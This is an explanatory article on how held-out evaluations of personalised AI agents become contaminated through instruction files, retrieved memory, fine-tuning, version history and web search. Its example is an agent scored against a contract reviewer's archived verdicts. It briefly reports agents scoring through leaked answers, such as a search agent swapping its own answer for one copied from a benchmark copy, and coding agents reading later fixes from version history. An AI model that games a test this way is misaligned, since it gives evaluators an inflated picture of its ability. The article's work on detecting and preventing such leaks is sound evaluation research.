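# Contamination of held-out evaluations when an agent's memory contains the person's past work

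## What is being tested when an agent is scored on one person's past work?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run searches and work through a task in several steps. People can set up an agent to work to one person's standards, such as a lawyer's or an editor's, by giving it that person's archive of drafts, decisions, review comments, messages and finished documents. They then usually test the agent on cases from the same archive, because the person's verdicts on those cases already exist. But the agent may have access to those verdicts too. Contamination means that a test case, its answer or a close copy is somewhere the agent can draw on, so the score no longer measures what people take it to measure.

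Suppose a contract reviewer has 400 past reviews on file, each with a contract, a verdict (sign it, send it back with changes, refuse it) and comments. The reviewer's employer sets 100 of these aside, gives the agent the rest, and then has it review the 100 contracts. The agent reaches the reviewer's verdict on 82 of them. It may have learned to judge contracts the way the reviewer does, but it may also have found some of those 82 verdicts, or something very like them, in the material it was working from.

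### The usual test

Cases set aside in this way are called held-out cases, and agreement is the share of them on which the agent's verdict matches the person's. Researchers use much the same design when they want a model to imitate a particular judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies and choose the better one or say they were neutral. The researchers split each annotator's 100 judgments on a dataset into a pool of 40 examples and a test set of 60. They put between one and eight examples in the model's prompt, some with the annotator's spoken reasons attached, and counted how often the model made the annotator's choice on the test set. No test item was used as an example. The best set-up beat the same model without any information about the annotator by 9.9 percentage points.

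*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' scores for about 300 product ideas, each of which a language model had derived from a patent. There was no fixed test set; the model predicted one score at a time after seeing up to nine others by the same expert. Because the ideas came from only 116 patents, many shared a patent with another idea. The researchers therefore kept the idea under test and every other idea from its patent out of the prompt's examples "to prevent leakage". Even so, a model that saw the expert's own past scores usually agreed with that expert better than a model that saw other experts' scores, and a model with only the written scoring guide often did hardly better than chance.

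That is decent evidence that a model can learn something about a person from their past judgments without being given the answer. It may not learn much, though. The experts differed a good deal in how harshly they scored, so a model could increase its agreement with an expert just by learning how harsh that expert is.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the examples and knew exactly what the model was shown. The contract reviewer's employer has less control and knowledge, because a working agent reads from sources that people and software have been adding to for months, often for reasons unrelated to testing.

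### Three carriers and when each enters the work

A carrier is any place from which the agent draws on the archive. The three carriers are instruction files, retrieved memory and fine-tuned weights, and they reach the agent at different moments. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives a good account of when two of them do, based on the source code of eleven agents. Most of these agents were built for programming, and they include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

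An instruction file is a text file of rules, checklists or examples that the agent reads before or during its work, usually named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md. Codex CLI joins every AGENTS.md file from the project's top folder down to the folder it is working in, and the result is in the model's context from the start of the session. Other agents, including Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, also add a subfolder's file when the agent opens something in that subfolder. OpenCode at first shows the model only a skill's name and description, and the model fetches the full text if it seems useful.

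Such files can also cover work other than programming. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a system that turns a person's work traces into a skill containing their review standards, ways of thinking and history of corrections. *mimeo* (2026) compiles an AGENTS.md file from a named expert's public writings. For the contract reviewer, the file might be a checklist ("refuse uncapped liability") with a few clauses from old contracts pasted in to show what the rule means.

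Retrieved memory consists of stored records that software searches for each task, placing the closest matches in the model's prompt. When a new contract comes in, for example, the software looks for past reviews that resemble it, and the model reads them together with the contract. The products Barbaste and colleagues examined follow this standard design less neatly. Hermes can search its past conversations on demand by matching words. OpenClaw can run a separate memory agent just before the main agent replies. Codex CLI condenses recent sessions into short memories in the background and inserts them into new sessions. OpenHands tells the model to write lasting facts directly into AGENTS.md, which makes those memories part of an instruction file.

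How a carrier's text reaches the model is a better guide to the risk it poses than the carrier's label. A checklist loaded at the start of a session is the same for every contract, but a memory search picks records because they resemble the current contract. If the store contains that same contract, a search that works properly will rank it near the top.

Fine-tuning, in this case, is further training of the model on one person's archive before any task begins. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a study of personalised models, lists it with retrieval and external memory among the techniques in current use. Fine-tuning leaves no memory file or search log to inspect, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a held-out review was in the training data has to rely on a record of that data, if somebody kept one, or on indirect tests of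 the model's behaviour.

If an agent uses all three carriers, the evaluator has to keep the held-out cases out of each. The employer might delete the 100 held-out reviews from the memory store but overlook the checklist, which a colleague wrote last spring after reading all 400 reviews.

### One score, two claims

Someone who reports that the agent agreed on 82 of 100 contracts may have either of two claims in mind:

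- *The matching claim*: on work that resembles the archive, the agent will give the verdict the person would give.
- *The standards claim*: the agent has learned the person's standards. A learned standard is a criterion taken from past work that the agent applies correctly to a case whose answer it has not seen.

A correct verdict can easily support the matching claim without supporting the standards claim. For example, a supplier might send the same agreement every year with new dates. Last year the reviewer sent it back because of the automatic renewal clause. This year's agreement is among the held-out cases, and the agent finds last year's review and sends the agreement back. Under the matching claim this is a legitimate success, because a sensible assistant would look up the precedent, and the agent will be right again if the supplier sends the agreement next year. Under the standards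 claim the success is a confound, because the agent would have given the same verdict without understanding why the reviewer dislikes automatic renewal. It might have passed the same term, differently worded, in a new supplier's contract. The agent succeeded by recall, which means it reproduced or adapted a stored answer to the same or nearly the same case.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a score's validity depends on the claim it is meant to support as well as on the measurement. In their example, a system's score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They call something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions, a criterion, and something one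 can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning, a construct. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. Agreement between the agent's verdicts and the reviewer's is a criterion, because the employer could check it by having both handle next month's contracts. "The reviewer's standards" are a construct, so counting matching verdicts doesn't measure them directly.

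Contamination therefore depends on the claim being tested. An old review in the memory store can be a legitimate aid under the matching claim but contamination under the standards claim. If the store contains the reviewer's verdict on the held-out contract itself, the score is contaminated under both claims, because future contracts won't have a verdict already on file. Even under the matching claim, last year's version of an agreement is a fair aid only to the extent that future work will repeat past work about as often as the test set does.

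The usual vocabulary for benchmarks needs adjusting for the same reason. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, where test items or near-copies appear in the training data, from task contamination, where the model has trained on many other examples of the same task. It suggests that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something closer to muscle memory. Task contamination is a defect in a test of a general-purpose model, but the contract agent is meant to be exposed to a great many of the reviewer's contracts. The paper's concern still applies under the standards claim, because an agent with long exposure to one kind of contract can reach correct verdicts on that kind without being able to do so on others.

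Luo and Peng (2026) point out in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that an agent can get an answer right by solving the task from the information the test's designers meant it to have, or by acquiring the answer along the way. Ordinary accuracy counts both as equally correct, so it leaves out how the agent reached the answer, which they call "success provenance". The designers of a public benchmark decide what the agent may consult, but nobody has decided this for a private archive, and the employer can't do so without first settling which claim the test is meant to support.

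An agent can agree with a person without drawing on that person's past work. *mimeo* compared an agent that had the expert's file with agents that had no file, only a one-line description of the expert, or a profile that a model had written without sources. On a fixed list of engineering issues, every version found 96 to 97 per cent. The tasks were few and evidently too easy to tell the versions apart, but the same can happen with contracts. If a clause is so bad that any competent reader would refuse it, the agent's refusal is not evidence that it recalled the reviewer's past work or captured anything specific to that reviewer.

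### How much of the answer leaks

Contamination also varies in degree. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. A whole review and a single telling remark both meet this definition, so it helps to ask exactly what leaked.

The most obvious leak occurs when one record in the agent's memory contains both the held-out contract and the reviewer's verdict on it, so the agent only has to copy the verdict. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a large collection of web pages used to train language models, calls this input-and-label contamination and considers a test set with this problem unfit for measuring performance. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the most severe of its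 leak types because it reduces the task to looking up a value.

The memory store may instead contain the case without its answer, such as a contract attached to an email but not the review of it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* calls the equivalent in training data "input contamination" and warns that it too can cause problems. In an office archive, other documents can reveal the answer even when the review is missing. The email may say that the client is nervous about the indemnity. The final signed version may be in another folder, and anyone who compares it with the draft can see which changes the reviewer asked for.

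Another leak is a near-duplicate with its answer, a case that differs from the held-out one in wording or detail but has in effect the same content and verdict, such as the supplier's yearly agreement. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study the equivalent in training data, which they call semantic duplicates. These are items worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Filters that compare wording catch few of them. Whether a near-duplicate counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested, more so than for the other two leaks, because a near-duplicate is exactly what people mean by a useful precedent.

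### Tests with memory and without

Researchers first worried that a model's training data might contain the test questions, and perhaps the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that agents with web search could also find the answers during the test. Luo and Peng also include tool use, memory and messages from other agents, so the concern now covers anything an agent can read while it is being tested.

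Most benchmark runs are not contaminated through memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) point out in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that evaluators nearly always put each question separately to a model that remembers no earlier interaction. Test items may still be in such a model's training data, but the model has no store of a person's past cases that could contain them.

However, these runs can misrepresent what users get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time without memory and 35 per cent of the time in the users' accounts. The study used models that are now old, and it concerned how varied the answers were, not leaks. Still, it is a fair reason to test a personalised system with its personal material switched on. The contract agent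 has to be tested this way, because without the archive nothing specific to the reviewer is left to test.

Anyone who turns on an agent's memory has to decide what may go into it. Benchmarks for agents with memory build in that decision. *Memory Tax* (2026), which measures what memory adds to an agent's performance, lets agents gather experience on one set of tasks and scores them on another. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores done through apps, agents gather experience on 147 tasks and are tested on 585. The benchmark's designers divided the tasks before any agent began storing anything. An employer who starts from an archive has to divide material that already exists, in which reviews quote earlier reviews and someone may have summarised the whole archive.

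## How do instruction files and checklists carry test cases?

Even if the colleague's checklist is only two pages long, a single line can reveal the verdict on a held-out contract. Such lines usually get in because someone pasted in an example, wrote a rule too narrowly, logged a correction or edited the file after seeing test results.

### Pasted examples

Examples make rules easier to follow. Suppose the contract reviewer's checklist contains this line, and the Norvane agreement is one of the held-out cases:

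> Refuse uncapped liability, as in clause 9.2 of the Norvane hosting agreement, which we declined to sign.

The agent reads the verdict before it opens the contract. A clean version keeps the rule but uses an example from outside the test set, or an invented one:

> Refuse uncapped liability, for example "the Customer shall bear all losses, whatever their amount".

The invented clause is clean only if its writer didn't get it by rewording clause 9.2. A search for names and copied phrases would easily find the first line but miss a reworded clause. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes such a search on prompts written by an optimiser, software that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. This optimiser could see every case the model had got right or wrong. Sixteen of the 19 prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark's examples, but the search couldn't detect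 paraphrases. The only safeguard against those was an instruction to the optimiser.

### Rules that fit one case

A rule can also give away a verdict without quoting anything:

> Send back any hosting agreement with a 90-day exit period and Danish governing law.

If only one contract in the archive fits this description, the line is that contract's verdict with the name removed. A clean rewrite gives the reviewer's reason, which applies to other contracts too:

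> Send back an agreement if its exit period is longer than we would need to move to another supplier.

The same problem occurs when software writes its own instruction files. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compares six ways of producing a skill file, five of which revise the file repeatedly after practice on training tasks. The researchers hid the test tasks until each method had produced its final file. Of the 36 final files, 21 improved the agent's score on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole improvement on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

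The files that carried over badly often turned details of one task, such as column names or an output file, into rules for every task. In one file, an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one became an instruction to always do so, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. Piao and colleagues offer these as examples and did not count how often each kind of rule occurred. The examples illustrate why an over-specific rule is hard to notice in a personal archive. If the case it came from is in the test set, the rule raises the score, and the harm appears only on later work.

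### Correction logs

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the May 2026 system that turns a colleague's work traces into a skill, is designed to record corrections. A user supplies chat logs, emails, review comments and other documents. One set of prompts extracts the colleague's working methods and review criteria into a file called work.md. Another extracts their style and how they deal with people into persona.md. The software combines the two files in SKILL.md, which the agent loads, and also produces a work-only and a persona-only version.

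The user can then correct the skill in ordinary language, for example by writing "she would push back here". If the correction concerns the work, the software rewrites the relevant section of the file or adds a new one. If it concerns expression or behaviour towards others, the software stores a record with three fields: scene, wrong and correct. The software also archives the old version and regenerates the files that agents load.

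A record of this kind has the same structure as a test item with its answer:

> Scene: Norvane asks for a 24-month renewal. Wrong: accept and add a note. Correct: push back and offer 12 months.

The clean rewrite describes the type of situation, provided the reviewer confirms that the response really is general:

> When a supplier asks for a renewal longer than the original term, the correct response is to push back and offer the original term, not to accept and add a note.

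People write corrections when the agent gets something wrong. If they were trying it out on held-out contracts, the log will contain answers to the cases it would otherwise have failed, which distorts the test more than leaking the same number of easy cases. Rewritten work sections are harder to audit than the three-field records because the correction becomes part of the surrounding text. Archived versions also need checking, since rolling back to one can restore a leaked answer that someone has since removed.

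On 28 May 2026 the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, figures that measure only deployment. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* reports no test of fidelity and does not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. It lists as an open question whether a colleague's skill catches the same review issues as the colleague. A study of this would have to exclude every scene in the correction log.

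### Editing the file after seeing the results

Suppose the employer runs the agent on the 100 held-out contracts, reads the 18 it got wrong, and adds a line to the checklist:

> Accept 60-day payment terms from public bodies.

The line is there because the agent wrongly sent back a held-out contract with a city council. The clean version could have exactly the same wording, if the reviewer had stated the rule when asked about payment terms in general, or if contracts outside the test set had shown it. An auditor can't tell the two apart by reading them, so the file needs a note of where each line came from:

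> Accept 60-day payment terms from public bodies. (Reviewer's answer to a general question about payment terms; no test contract consulted.)

The score can rise even if nobody reads the 18 misses. Suppose ten versions of the checklist are equally good, each with an 80 per cent chance of a match on any contract. On 100 contracts, chance alone moves a version's score by about 4 points in either direction (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04). If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average about 86, and an employer who keeps that version will report a 6-point gain that doesn't exist. The effect is smaller if the agent gets most contracts always right or always wrong, because repeated runs differ less.

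Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured this effect for three optimisers that rewrite skill files. They used the original file's results to estimate its chance of solving each task in the development set, the small set of tasks on which an optimiser compares versions. They then simulated "new" versions identical to the original and applied each optimiser's own rule for keeping a version, so any gain had to come from selection. With development sets of at most 30 tasks, the simulated gains were as large as those the optimisers reported. On fresh tasks, the 16 files the optimisers had produced had a success rate only 0.1 points higher than the original's, on average.

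Editing can still help. The original file was a competent one written by a person. When Zhou and colleagues had two of the optimisers start from a three-word file instead, their edits raised success on fresh business-workflow tasks by 18 and 19 points, though customer-service tasks showed no gain. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on the cases used for editing and 5.2 on test cases, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. In *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), selection did harm in a stress test with made-up labels, where the prompts that reused more of the validation examples scored well on those examples and poorly on others. In an easier test, every prompt scored perfectly on both sets, so there was nothing to overfit.

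More rounds of editing can lower test scores. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) followed one optimiser on spreadsheet tasks. The version that did best in validation scored 54.75 on the test, and the version after eight rounds scored 47.00.

This matters for the reviewer's employer because people normally write such a file by repeatedly testing and editing it. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that helps people who aren't engineers do this. Authors write test prompts, run them and compare two versions of a skill, and the model that judges the outputs doesn't know which version produced which. Each test starts in a clean context, so one run can't influence the next. But an author can still revise the file until it passes those same tests. That is a reasonable way to build a checklist, as long as the reported score comes from other cases.

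*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes a workable procedure. Its researchers measured the existing prompts on 47 held-out consultations, chose between new prompts on 20 others, and then used the held-out set once more at the end. Improvements of five to seven points on the 20 consultations did not appear on the held-out ones. Under their final rule, they adopted a new prompt only if it beat the old one on the held-out set. An earlier, looser rule had let through a prompt that later produced 21.9 per cent false alarms on new data. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) suggests another remedy, the reusable holdout, a statistical method designed to keep a test set valid under repeated use.

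### Questions taken from the file's own sources

A tester can also create the overlap by writing the test from the material that went into the file. Timothy Kassis did this in *mimeo* (September 2026) and explains how it affects the result. He built files on four AI researchers, Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean, and wrote ten questions about each one's recorded statements. Twenty of the 40 questions concerned widely repeated material. The other 20 concerned statements found in only one source, and 19 of those questions asked for a quotation or phrase.

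Kassis kept the four conditions of his engineering test and added a fifth, in which the agent had the results of a keyword search over the pages he had used to build the file. Four models graded the answers against a fixed key without being shown which condition each answer came from. The agent with the file got all 20 obscure questions right, according to every grader. With keyword search, it got 15 to 17 right. In the other three conditions (no file, a one-line description, and a profile written from memory), it never got more than 10 right.

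Kassis wrote each question from an item in the same processed corpus that the file came from, and used that item as the answer key. He says a perfect score for the file was "close to guaranteed by the design". The other conditions are more informative. The three without the corpus indicate how much the model already knew. The search is a fair comparison because it had access to the same pages. With only 20 questions, its deficit of three to five could easily be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that access to a person's work helps an agent recall what they said, but it doesn't show that a compiled file is better than a search. The equivalent for the contract reviewer would be to ask the agent what the reviewer decided in the same reviews that the checklist summarises.

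Kassis also tried to test judgment. He wrote 16 new scenarios, four per expert, that each required applying one of the expert's principles without naming the expert. In one, the right choice was to reformulate a failing 100-layer network with residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) instead of tuning it further. Graders required both the expected choice and the reasoning behind it. Every condition scored between 94 and 100 per cent, including the agent with no file. The model already treated these principles as ordinary good practice, so the scenarios left little room for the file to help and could not show whether it transferred any judgment.

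*mimeo* therefore recommends testing decisions on which the expert's documented view differs from what the model would do anyway. For the reviewer, those are contracts on which an agent without the checklist gives a different verdict from the reviewer's. The employer should run that agent on each contract more than once, because a single miss may be due to chance, and choosing contracts it missed by chance would make any checklist look helpful.

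### Rules for keeping answers out

Benchmark designers have had to decide what a skill file may contain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 tasks and required each skill to help with a class of problems, never with one instance. They forbid:

- task-specific filenames, paths and identifiers;
- constants, unexplained numbers and values taken from the task's specification;
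- exact sequences of commands that solve a task;
- references to particular tests, and expected outputs.

Authors must also write the skill independently of the benchmark, and the task's instructions must not specify which skill to use. An AI agent checks every submission for leaks, and the project rejects tasks that fail. Human maintainers then review the rest.

Li and colleagues ran each task with and without its skills, keeping the model, the surrounding software and the task environment the same. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the average success rate rose from 33.9 per cent without skills to 50.5 per cent with them. This paired design would be useful to the reviewer's employer. If the agent agrees with the reviewer on 82 contracts with the checklist and on 70 without it, the checklist accounts for a net gain of 12, and the agent may need no knowledge of the reviewer to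 match the other 70. A file full of answers would produce an even larger gain, so the employer can't tell from the difference whether those 12 came from learned standards or leaked verdicts, and the audit has to come before the comparison.

The comparison also depends on whether the agent reads the file. When Kassis left the choice to the agent, it opened the expert's file in only 5 of 16 runs. In *SkillsBench*, agents opened a skill in anywhere from 46 to 99 per cent of runs. A contaminated skill may therefore have little effect in one test and a large effect in the next, so an evaluator should check the logs to see whether the agent opened it. An agent that remembers an earlier attempt may also not need the skill. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, adopt the same leakage rules and run their main comparison with memory off, in a new workspace each time. They have not yet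 published results.

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system that repairs skills after failed runs, so it can't forbid all contact with the task. Its audit distinguishes what the system may use during a repair from what may stay in the file afterwards. The system may use the task's instructions, visible files and error messages. The finished skill may not contain final answers, copied solution steps, guesses about hidden tests, one-off values or procedures that only work for the audited task. To catch such procedures, the audit checks whether a rule's trigger describes a type of failure or a particular instance. The researchers read a sample of finished skills by hand and found no direct answer leakage, but they note that visible test feedback can still encourage overfitting.

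The audit can't remove the effect of selection either. *SKILLREVISE* revises a skill up to three times, tests each revision on the same task and keeps the best version. On SkillsBench tasks, this raised one model's success rate from 36 per cent without a skill to 62 per cent. This is good evidence that feedback on a task helps a system repair a skill for that task, but some of the gain may come from having several attempts. An employer who revised the checklist against each held-out contract in this way would get a similarly inflated success rate.

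Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, use a barrier to prevent contamination instead of inspecting for it later. Their system sees the task's instructions and input files while it builds a skill, but not the reference solution or the real tests. It gathers knowledge from the web, with the benchmark's name removed from every search, and a separate model session writes practice tests. The real tests stay outside the container in which the system works. The researchers audited the logs and found no reference to the real tests in the agents' activity. They disclose one exception to the barrier, a single pass-or-fail signal from the real tests that can prompt the system to write deeper practice tests. That signal gives only one bit of information about the answer, but a person who gets such a bit after every edit can use it to tune a file.

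On a set of social-reasoning tasks, the score peaked at 82.7 per cent with a limit of three rounds of refinement and fell to 78.0 per cent with a limit of ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting the practice tests.

For the contract reviewer, a barrier would let whoever writes the checklist see only the other 300 reviews. It should exclude the held-out contracts as well as their verdicts, because a writer who has read the contracts can tailor rules to them. This is stricter than OpenSkill's barrier. The reviewer is an awkward choice to write the checklist because they decided all 400 cases and probably remember some.

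### When a real threshold looks like a leak

These rules suit benchmarks better than they suit personal standards. Anthropic says that skills which encode a team's preferences, such as a review of non-disclosure agreements against set criteria, are "only as valuable as their fidelity to your actual workflow". Such criteria often contain numbers. Suppose the checklist has this line:

> Refuse a liability cap below 150 per cent of annual fees.

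An automated audit that forbids unexplained constants would flag an instruction that contains an unexplained figure, even though the figure may be what the reviewer believes. Deleting the instruction would make the agent worse at the job. The same instruction would pass the trigger check in *SKILLREVISE* because it applies to a whole class of contracts, even if somebody had worked out the figure from a held-out case.

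An auditor can first check whether the rest of the archive supports a figure as precise as 150 per cent. For example, in the other 300 reviews the reviewer may have refused every cap up to 120 per cent and accepted every cap of 200 per cent or more. Any threshold between those figures would fit. If only held-out contracts have caps in that range, the figure of 150 came from them or from something the reviewer said, and the auditor should look for the email or policy note. Before showing the reviewer the checklist, the auditor can also ask what cap they require.

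For a more direct test, the auditor makes copies of a contract that differ only in the cap, say 130, 145, 155 and 170 per cent, and has the reviewer judge them among other work. If the verdict changes at about 150 per cent, the reviewer does apply that threshold. If the reviewer refuses all four because the supplier has no insurance, the number was incidental to the original case.

Counting how many contracts a line affects also helps. A line that decides one held-out contract and nothing else is suspect, though it may be a genuine standard that rarely comes up. A model can help choose which files to examine first. Piao and colleagues had a model score finished skill files by reading them, and it ranked 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the test results. But it predicted the effect of single edits poorly, and an auditor of personal standards has to judge single lines.

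A checklist threshold can accurately describe the reviewer's standard and still leak test answers. If the colleague worked out the figure of 150 from three held-out contracts, the agent's success on those contracts is no evidence that it can apply the standard to a contract whose answer didn't shape the file. The employer can keep the threshold in the working checklist and replace those three contracts in the test.

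## How does retrieved memory supply answers to held-out cases?

Unlike a checklist, which reveals a verdict only if someone has written it in, a memory store is a copy of the archive, so it contains the held-out verdicts unless someone removes them.

### Why the search finds the leaked copy

Retrieval usually works in four steps. The software first indexes the records by splitting long ones into passages and storing each passage's words along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a contract comes in, the software or the agent turns it into a query. The software then ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. The top few go into the model's prompt.

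A common score is the cosine similarity between the query's embedding q and a record's embedding r:

(q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

The similarity score between a query and a record can't exceed 1, and a record with the same text as the query scores exactly 1. So when the query is the test case, no other record can outrank an exact copy of it.

Suppose the store holds 3,000 records, one of which contains a held-out contract and its verdict, and the search returns five. Because the search picks records by similarity, the leaked one will reach the prompt in nearly every run. If it picked at random, that would happen in about one run in 600.

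The search can still miss a leaked verdict. The passage that matches the contract may not be the one that gives the verdict, or the agent may search for "automatic renewal" instead of using the whole contract as its query. Better retrieval makes such misses rarer. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which the agent can search for up to 20 rounds. Each search merges the five best keyword matches with the five best embedding matches. During training, the agent's reward was the share of the relevant records it found. On a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the system scored 52.1 with both kinds of search and 45.9 without keyword search.

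### What is left after the review is deleted

Suppose the employer deletes the reviewer's file on the held-out Norvane agreement. The store may still contain:

- a later draft in which Norvane has capped the liability
- the email telling the sales team that the company won't sign
- a colleague's reply that quotes the reviewer's comment on clause 9.2
- a note the agent wrote after an earlier session: "Norvane: refused over liability"
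- a review of another supplier that cites Norvane as a precedent.

Most of these contain the supplier's name, so a keyword search will find them easily. Deleting the full review moves them up the ranking, because the review was the strongest match.

Memory software makes further copies. Yan and colleagues' system keeps each session in full, writes a short memo about it, and combines the memos into a summary for each folder. If someone deletes only the session, the memo and the folder summary can still contain the verdict. *MemLeak* (2026) addresses a similar problem in memories that hold both text and images. It proposes measuring the share of facts that an agent still reveals through one medium after someone has withdrawn them from the other.

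The precedent is the easiest item to overlook because it belongs to another case. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, found the same difficulty in Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in building predictive models. Some earlier evaluations excluded test competitions from an agent's knowledge by name, but this doesn't exclude later competitions that build on them. For example, the second AI Mathematical Olympiad prize is a separate competition from the first, but one of its gold-medal solutions reuses code from the winner of the first.

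### Version history

Shared workspaces also keep old versions of documents. In 2025, developers reported that some coding agents had found test answers in stored versions of a project's code. The agents had to fix old bugs in public projects, but their copies of the projects also contained later changes, including the fixes.

If a test leaves the answer in the agent's workspace, the test is at fault. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that an agent that looks there isn't being malicious, since a developer trying to understand the bug would do the same.

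*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares results on identical files with and without the later history. Removing the history lowered three models' scores by 3.3 to 6.9 points. Two other models, when told to inspect the history, scored 17 and 21 points higher with it than without it. The contract agent's situation is closer to the second case, because people give an agent a memory store so that it will consult past work.

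Evaluators can wrongly trust a test that has been only partly cleaned. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) examines runs in which the software that prepared the tests had removed later history only from Python projects. After the researchers removed it from the other projects too, none of eight models scored higher than before, and one lost 8 points.

The same problem can occur in office work when someone restores a contract to the supplier's original version, because tracked changes, comment threads and saved versions may still show what the reviewer deleted.

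### Measurements from web search

The most detailed measurements of leaks through retrieval come from agents that search the web. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions, which they ran four times. They logged every source the agents retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if a source's address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets.

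The contamination rate was about 3.4 per cent for all three agents on Humanity's Last Exam, around 1 per cent on SimpleQA, and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent on GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one in the dataset. On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and another's was about 20 points higher. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions.

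Such gaps could arise because the contaminated questions were easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent, which is much better evidence that the leaked answers mattered. The effect on a whole benchmark is small, though, because a loss of 15 points on 3.4 per cent of the questions lowers the total by about half a point. The address check missed copies on other sites, so the true contamination rate may be higher.

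Wang and colleagues looked at what the retrieved pages contained in their June 2026 study of six medical benchmarks, with 6,803 questions in all. Most of their results concern Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full search logs are public. They distinguish three levels of leak and use a different detector for each:

- *Benchmark metadata*: the search returns an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. The detector matches patterns in addresses.
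- *Question context*: a page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. The detector measures the longest run of text that the page shares with the question.
- *Explicit answer*: a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model judges this from the page.

The researchers compared the agent's provisional answer at the turn when a leak occurred with its answer one turn later. These are the results for MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams:

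| Leak | Events | Correct at that turn | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | 7,543 | 27.7% | 16.6% |
| Question context | 569 | 14.2% | 25.7% |
| Explicit answer | 769 | 19.3% | 79.5% |

The figures are noisy because a turn without an answer counts as wrong. Still, an explicit answer had by far the largest effect, on the other benchmarks too. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. An address that merely pointed to a benchmark was a poor sign that the agent had benefited, which is a fair criticism of Han and colleagues' check.

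Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 per cent, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8 per cent and its score of 20.8 per cent on questions without any metadata leak. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can account for at most 2 points of that difference. The rest may come from weaker leaks or from differences in difficulty, which the researchers assumed to be small.

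A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It answered 99 per cent correctly with web search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks probably added little to its score.

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, audited five more recent search agents and found benchmark material in 2.1 to 11.2 per cent of runs. Blocking it lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points. For the agent that lost most, accuracy on the affected runs fell from 91.6 to 46.5 per cent. One leak they describe is access to earlier agents' records of how they solved the task. The contract agent's own session notes could leak answers in the same way.

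### From the web to a private archive

None of these rates can be carried over to the contract agent, because they depend on how much the searchable material overlaps with the source of the test. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they tested Valyu, a research agent that relies largely on curated sources, on 100 MedQA questions. But most questions leaked when they tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a medical research database that Valyu can search. (The paper gives the rate as 65 per cent in one place and 78 in another.) With a private archive, the overlap is complete at the start because the store and the test have the same source.

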